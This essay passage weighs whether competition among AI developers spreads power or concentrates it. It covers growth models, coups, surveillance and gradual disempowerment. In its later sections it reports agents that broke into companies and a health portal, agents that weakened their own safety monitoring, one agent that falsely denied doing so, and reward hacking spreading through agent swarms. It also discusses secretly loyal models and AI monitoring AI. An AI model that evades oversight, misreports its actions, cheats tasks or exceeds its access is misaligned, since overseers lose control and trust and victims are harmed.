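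*All Watched Over*, a July 2026 essay on the blog of the OpenAI safety researcher Boaz Barak, recalls the Californian hackers of the 1970s, who hoped small, cheap machines would free people from IBM's mainframes. Personal computers partly fulfilled that hope. AI has gone the other way, because models keep improving when developers give them more computing power, data and electricity. The essay warns that power could concentrate by default, in a few companies or in the AI itself. It rejects putting the government or a careful laboratory in charge, noting that American officials used real Soviet spies and real terrorists to justify taking away people's freedoms. Barak and Verdon largely agree on these points, but they differ over whether the market will spread power by itself or whether legislators and institutions must act to spread it.

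### How a small lead can grow

Verdon told Fridman that he expects "one big exponential" instead of a hyperbolic singularity. The difference matters to everyone behind the leader. As Buterin explained to 80,000 Hours, if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead gets bigger. The worst case is a sudden leap, in which the first developer to make some discovery uses it to make all the remaining discoveries.

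Let *C* be an AI's capability, and suppose that it grows at the rate

d*C*/d*t* = *aC*ⁿ,

where *a* is a constant and *n* measures how strongly AI speeds up its own development. If *n* is 1, growth is exponential. If capability doubles every six months, a company six months behind always has half the leader's capability. If *n* is 2, growth is hyperbolic, and capability would become infinite on a particular date. When the leader is *t* years from that date, its advantage over a company six months behind is

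(*t* + 0.5)/*t*.

| Leader's time to the limit | Leader's advantage with exponential growth | Leader's advantage with hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 1.25 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.1 years (5 weeks) | 2 times | 6 times |
| 0.05 years (18 days) | 2 times | 11 times |

Growth can't continue to infinity, so it would slow at some point, perhaps because of a shortage of chips or electricity. The question is how far ahead the leader would be by then. If the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, *n* is below 1 and a lead shrinks. With *n* at one half, a developer that is six months ahead has 1.78 times its rival's capability after two years but only 1.11 times after ten.

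The table shows that a race that looks close may not stay close. Two years before the limit, the second-place company has 80 per cent of the leader's capability on the hyperbolic path, closer than it ever gets on the exponential one. Verdon's list of competitors is good evidence that nobody was far ahead in AI in 2023, but it is little help in telling which path the companies were on. Amodei's report that AI is now speeding up its own development is a reason to take the hyperbolic path more seriously.

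The best evidence for Verdon's argument is that open-weight models have kept pace with closed ones. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog, puts the best open-weight models about six months behind the best closed models. It reports that the gap has been steady for several years and predicts that it will stay so. If capability doubles every six months, anyone with enough hardware could run a model half as capable as the leading one and pay only the running costs.

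Alexander's blog also mentions a safety advantage of the gap. If the companies' models were safe but open ones were dangerous, the safe models would have six months to warn people and help them prepare, though a leader who wanted power would have the same six months.

The gap between open-weight models and the frontier is wider than a comparison of published models suggests. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an Axios report that AI companies are developing models some of their employees consider too powerful ever to release. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open-weight model six months behind the published frontier is nine months behind the company's internal model. If capability doubles every six months, the internal model is 2.8 times as capable as the open-weight model, rather than twice as capable.

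Verdon himself sees competition failing. He told Hsu that Anthropic seems close to creating a "singleton", a single AI that dominates all others, and that there is no market demand for one. He blames the ideas of effective altruists for this, and wants people to join other laboratories or contribute to open-source AI. But Anthropic took the lead by selling models that customers chose to buy, under an administration whose AI policy Verdon praised as libertarian. If a market with so few rules can come that close to producing a singleton, the outcome he fears most, competition isn't a dependable safeguard.

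### Coups without soldiers

In *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) explain how a leader might turn such an advantage into political power. People who wanted to seize a country have historically needed many others to help them. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow sent tanks into the city and detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, but the elite troops they were counting on would not storm the Russian parliament. The coup collapsed within three days. A leader with machines that could do the work of soldiers and officials would not need their cooperation.

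Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers. A head of state could replace people with AI that is openly loyal to him, for example by ordering military robots that obey him even when he breaks the law. Somebody inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which the models might hide until the army and the civil service depended on them. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that far surpasses all other AI at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. None of these dangers requires an AI that disobeys, and better methods of making AI do what its owner wants also make it more useful to an owner who wants to rule.

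An accelerationist can answer that wide access to AI prevents the third danger. Davidson and his co-authors partly agree, since they want companies to share powerful capabilities with several independent parties. They also want companies to make models that refuse to help with a coup, and outsiders to check those models for hidden loyalties. Open-weight models help a little with such checks because anybody can examine them, though nobody has a method that reliably finds a well-hidden loyalty. They help much less against an army of robots, because even an excellent chatbot doesn't enable a citizen to stop a general who commands 100,000 machines.

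Competition can both hinder and help a government that wants to misuse AI. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company can act as a check on the state, and that doing so can harm the company. Verdon told Hsu that Anthropic's clash with the administration was a case of centralised power backfiring, and that it would not have happened if OpenAI's and xAI's models had been as good as Anthropic's.

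He may be right about that, but the reason isn't entirely comforting. Suppose each AI company has a 70 per cent chance of refusing an order to spy on the public. With one supplier, the government has a 30 per cent chance of success. With four equally good suppliers that decide independently, it has a 76 per cent chance that at least one agrees. But a single supplier would be much better placed to seize power itself. Having several suppliers therefore protects the public from a company that becomes too powerful, while protection from the state has to come from laws that bind all of them.

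Companies and states can also form close ties without any safety regulation. In his Techdirt essay calling e/acc authoritarian, Mike Brock, a former technology executive, accuses the Trump administration of using tariffs to push other countries into accepting Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. Verdon, by contrast, counts Musk among those bringing balance to AI, but adds that Musk needs competitors too.

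### Facial recognition and protest in China

AI already helps some governments control their people. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and colleagues used a news database to identify 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and compared them with nearly 3 million government contracts. In the quarter after an incident, local authorities bought significantly more facial-recognition AI, along with high-resolution cameras.

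Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether police purchases of facial recognition reduced unrest. Weather affects how likely people are to protest, but it doesn't depend on what the police have bought. In places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition, weather that usually encourages protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that they could not estimate the effect on unrest directly. If a city with better surveillance is also better at silencing journalists, some protests there may be missing from the news.

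The companies also benefited. In the two years after winning a contract for facial recognition, they produced about 49 per cent more software than before, including products for private customers, and they became more likely to export. Competition and innovation worked much as Verdon describes, but with the police as the customer. This is the clearest evidence that a lively AI industry and an authoritarian state can strengthen each other.

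Accelerationists can fairly reply that China was authoritarian long before it had this technology, and that they want to separate AI from the state. The surveillance also isn't all-powerful. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though the police later traced some of the demonstrators. Buterin, who was born in Russia, told 80,000 Hours that the authorities there also let a protest take place, then use cameras and AI to identify participants and knock on their doors days or months later.

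### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anybody seizing it. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, people's wishes will matter less, even if every AI does what its owner asks.

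Strikes show how this dependence gives workers power over governments. In August 1980 shipyard workers in Gdańsk stopped work, and the strikes that followed forced Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union. The union survived martial law and won the partly free elections of 1989. If robots had built the ships, the government could have ignored the workers. Dependence on taxpayers has a similar effect. Individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of the American federal government's revenue. If most of the money came from a few AI companies instead, politicians would have more reason to please the companies and less to please voters, as in some states that depend on oil revenue.

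Kulveit and colleagues think these losses would reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence politicians, who could then change the rules in the companies' favour. People might notice and object, but they would increasingly get their news and advice from AI, and by then they would have little to bargain with.

Competition, which Verdon sees as protection against tyranny, drives this process. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a divided market, the slower companies keep people in charge and the faster ones let AI decide. Companies run by AI would then have 90 per cent of the market after 27 years, although no AI had tried to take over and no manager had wanted this to happen. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as "roon", who already sees something like this. Roon says that organisations, whatever their original goal, end up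 bringing the machine world about faster and "giving more of oneself to it".

Verdon accepts that people may "dilute" themselves when many workers are AIs, but he expects everyone to gain from the growth. He thinks people will merge with AI to some degree, as they have begun to with their phones, and that trade can align humans with machines as it aligns people with companies. *All Watched Over* also replies that an economy is ultimately about what people value. Gold is expensive because other people want it, and people may likewise keep valuing what other people make.

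Both replies are plausible for people who own something. Someone who lives on wages and loses them has nothing to trade, however much other people's AI produces. Amodei has suggested, while stressing his uncertainty, that AI systems might one day distribute resources among people according to what the systems judge worth rewarding. *All Watched Over* objects that this looks rather close to a benevolent dictatorship.

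Permanent powerlessness isn't strictly tyranny if nobody in particular is in charge. But accelerationists consider permanent stagnation, which they expect from a pause, as bad as tyranny, so they should judge permanent powerlessness caused by rapid development the same way. People would also lose power slowly, which would give voters a chance to respond while they still have influence, for example by giving everyone a share in the companies.

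### Agents that break in and cheat

AI itself might also end up in control. On Manifold, Verdon said that safety advocates wrongly imagine AI as a greedy human. He said today's models have little or no interest in their own survival, and compared them to the man without a memory in the film *Memento* because they do some work from a set of notes and then get shut down. He thinks people who dwell on disaster make it more likely, as when a company trains a model for cyberattacks to study the danger and so creates it. If machines ever want to survive, he says, they will have reason to fight the people who talk of bombing data centres.

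Several AI agents did a lot of harm in 2026 without any sign of wanting to survive. In the break-ins Anthropic disclosed that summer, its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation. The company concluded that the models had discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report that competitors' models also broke into companies.

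Other cases happened outside cybersecurity tests. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health insurance portal in June, and the government heard about it only in September. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so.

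The tests partly support Verdon's point about cyberattacks, since the companies had asked the models to attack something. None of the incidents came close to a takeover, and Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the breach there minor. The incidents are more damaging to his claim that the market will select safe AI, because several of the world's strongest competitors had similar failures within months of each other. Verdon told Fridman that customers who are liable for what their AI does won't buy an unreliable one. Fridman objected that buyers often lack information and that some people deceive them, and Verdon replied that this is why free speech matters. But the victims of the Australian breach didn't know about it for months, so they couldn't have spoken about it during that time.

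A balance between many AIs also requires them not to fail together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Sumer Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by cheating. The experiments used six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated on their own, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, and agents carried the habit to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

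Suppose five AIs watch each other, and each has a 2 per cent chance of cheating. If they decide independently, the chance that all five cheat is about 3 in a billion. Now suppose that once one cheats, each of the others has a 44 per cent chance of following. The chance that at least one starts is nearly 10 per cent, and the chance that the other four all follow is nearly 4 per cent. The chance that all five cheat is then roughly 1 in 280, about a million times higher than if they decided independently.

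The result shows that having many AIs doesn't guarantee as many independent checks. But cheating on a task is very different from plotting against humanity, and AIs with different owners and purposes might influence each other less than teammates do. An accelerationist could also take the result as an argument for more variety among AIs.

Some safety researchers also want a balance, but one that favours trustworthy AI. Mowshowitz summarises a proposal by Barak to monitor AI with other AI and keep trustworthy systems far enough ahead that untrustworthy ones can't endanger the world. Barak thinks people will quickly lose control on the present path. He also thinks his plan requires a cap on the rate of progress, which he doesn't know how to set or enforce. Mowshowitz would rather not build superintelligence, because he considers every plan he has seen for keeping people in charge of it either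 unstable or worse than handing over control.

### Leahy and the limits of competition

Verdon debated Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, for three hours in MLStreetTalk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). They first discussed whether governments should ban any technology at all, and soon turned to leaded petrol.

Leaded petrol is a good test of Verdon's theory. From the 1920s oil companies added lead to petrol because it was a cheap way to make engines run smoothly. Drivers were satisfied, but the lead poisoned everybody who breathed the exhaust, especially children. A driver who paid more for unleaded petrol would hardly have changed the air he breathed, so competition favoured leaded petrol. The United States began to restrict lead in the 1970s and banned it in petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and it did not become a police state as a result. However,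 the harm from lead was slow enough for people to measure it and change the law, which might not be true of a harm from superintelligence.

The two men also discussed whether anyone should publish designs for F-16 fighter jets. Verdon's wish to spread AI widely is easiest to defend for tools that protect people at least as well as they help attackers. The more an AI resembles a weapon, the more his argument depends on everyone being able to deter everyone else. A rough balance of power among European states in 1914 did not prevent the First World War.

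Mowshowitz took detailed notes for *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*. He was surprised by how similar Verdon's and Leahy's worldviews were to each other and to his own, but he accuses Verdon of repeatedly making a modest claim and then switching to a much stronger one. He also noticed that Verdon briefly admitted to ultimately valuing things other than energy and growth. This matters because anyone who also values freedom has to ask whether growth serves it, a question thermodynamics can't be used to answer. Mowshowitz is hardly neutral, since he describes Verdon's behaviour on Twitter very harshly.

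Leahy argued that society must limit competition. Mowshowitz explains this as the ordinary social contract, in which people give up violence and the state enforces the bargain. Verdon didn't seem alarmed at the time but later publicly accused Leahy of calling for violence, which Mowshowitz dismisses as nonsense. Verdon's deeper worry is more reasonable, because whoever enforces the limits has power over all the competitors.

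A market without limits may not stay competitive. Standard Oil once refined about 90 per cent of America's oil. The federal government broke the company up through a lawsuit that began in November 1906 and ended with a Supreme Court ruling in May 1911. If an AI company's capability doubled every six months, it would grow about 500-fold during a case of that length. To keep the AI market competitive, officials would have to act before one company got far ahead, so they would need to know what the leading companies are building before it goes on sale.
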